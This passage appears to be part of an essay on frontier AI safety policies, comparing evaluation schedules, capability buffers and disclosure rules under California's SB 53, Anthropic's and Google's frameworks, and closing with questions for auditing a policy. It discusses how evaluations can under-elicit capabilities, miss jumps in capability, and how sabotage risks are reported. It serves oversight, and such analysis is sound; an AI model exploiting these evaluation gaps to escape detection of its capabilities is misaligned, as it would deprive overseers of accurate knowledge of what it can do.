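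California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Three months is the shortest regular interval in any of these texts, and it applies to the models that outsiders know least about. But the law only requires summaries of assessments the company has made, not new tests every three months.

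In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would give evaluators and engineers time to act on test results, whereas an evaluation interval limits how far a company goes before it tests. Even 60 days would cover the month that Anthropic once allowed for testing and a decision. But the hypothetical company needed three and a half months for results and safeguards, so 90 days would be two weeks too short.

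The wait would also follow the pace of development, since it would begin with each much stronger model rather than on a fixed date. Other work would presumably continue during the wait. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.4 in 60 days and 1.7 in 90. If it grows 81-fold a year, the factors are 2.1 and 3.0. A law would also have to define "much stronger", which again raises the problem of choosing a scale.

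### How the companies kept to their schedules

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed where it had fallen short. Its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, and cited this experience when it extended the interval to six months. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, evaluators had not designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer. They had also replaced some placeholder autonomy tasks with better ones without updating the policy, which still named the old tasks.

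The three-day delay was listed first but mattered least, because effective compute that grows ninefold a year grows by less than 2% in three days. The missing techniques could have mattered far more, since such techniques are often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, although Anthropic thought the risk of serious under-elicitation was low. A company could meet every deadline and still miss a much larger error in its tests.

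Anthropic explained the missing buffer by saying that its techniques could not predict one confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

A break in the trend violates the assumption of smooth improvement. Epoch AI later dated the acceleration in its public index to April 2024, six months before Anthropic wrote this. But nostalgebraist analysed companies individually and found that Anthropic's trend didn't bend until late 2025, so the assumption seems to have held for its models for about another year. By the time the assumption failed, the policy no longer contained a numerical buffer to widen.

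Testing had also become less conclusive by then. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was a reasonable response to an unclear test, because the decision to write a report no longer depended on a clear result.

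Anthropic has so far published two Risk Reports under the new schedule, in February and August 2026, about as far apart as its policy allows. METR found that the August report understated the acceleration, so a report can be published on time and still lead readers to underestimate the pace.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in preview in March 2025, reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google said in its Gemini 2.5 technical report that it would test cyber capabilities more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, also met the alert threshold, but Google judged that it was still below the critical level.

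If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would have grown a little more than fourfold between those releases. If the March model had just entered a 6x buffer, the November model would still have been below the critical level. Google's judgement is therefore consistent with its original buffer but doesn't confirm it, because Google has not published the growth in effective compute between the two models or the size of its buffer at the time.

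Gemini 3 Pro solved almost all of the older cyber challenges but none of the newer ones end to end, so Google could not use either set to measure how quickly the model was approaching the critical level. Google needed tests of intermediate difficulty, or partial scores on the newer challenges, to tell how much of the buffer was left.

The extra analysis Google needed for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think adds to the delay term in the buffer rule. This delay can be longest for the models nearest the threshold, when the company has the least room for it.

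### Fixed steps or judgement

The companies have a good case against relying on preset tests and numbers. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a predefined test could miss new risks, or be far more cautious than the real threshold requires. Its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic now says it can't specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead asks developers for a strong argument that they are safe.

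OpenAI's point about reasoning models supports this. An evaluation interval based on compute is only as reliable as the measurement of compute, and by 2025 much of the progress came from training that older measurements did not count. Evaluators' time is also limited. If evaluating every three months keeps them from building a test that can detect the danger, a shorter interval may reduce safety.

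*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's latest update, welcomes some of the changes, including a new tier of lower capability levels, but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic concedes that part of this criticism applies to its own approach, since one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It recommends that outside bodies set the standard.

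*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also objects that a company may notice a jump in capability too late. Evaluating at a fixed step doesn't depend on anyone noticing the jump.

Fixed numbers also make failures visible. Anthropic's policy set a date and required a 6x buffer, so the company could report that it was three days late and lacked the buffer in one area. Nobody could check a promise to test "regularly" in this way. Anthropic has kept some of this advantage by setting a six-month limit on its reports and commissioning an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures.

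The companies' arguments are strong reasons to add other triggers to a compute step, but weaker reasons to remove it. A developer can run cheap automated tests after every doubling of effective compute, and hold full evaluation rounds less often unless those tests show warning signs. This leaves evaluators time to improve their methods. Uncertainty about the right buffer is a reason to publish an estimate with a wide range, which the company can correct when the trend changes, and perhaps to choose a buffer near the top of that range.

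### Questions to ask of a policy

A reader can check any company's schedule with the following questions. The reader can answer the first three using only the text of the policy and an assumed growth rate, but will usually need information from the company to answer the others.

- What starts a full round of evaluations: compute, a date, a release or somebody's judgement? If there are several triggers, which comes first at the current pace?
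- How much could effective compute grow between two rounds if progress became twice as fast?
- Does the deadline apply to starting the tests, finishing them or publishing the results?
- Does training continue while evaluators analyse the results and engineers prepare safeguards, and for how long?
- How far below the capability threshold is the alert threshold, in effective compute, and which backtest supports that distance?
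- How large an elicitation gap does the buffer cover, and did the evaluators use fine-tuning, good tools and a large token budget?
- What is the steepest change in slope that the schedule could survive?
- Does the schedule cover models that the company uses only internally, and does it do so for every type of threat?
- Who can raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, and does the company have to publish the change?
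- Could an outsider find out that the company had missed a round?
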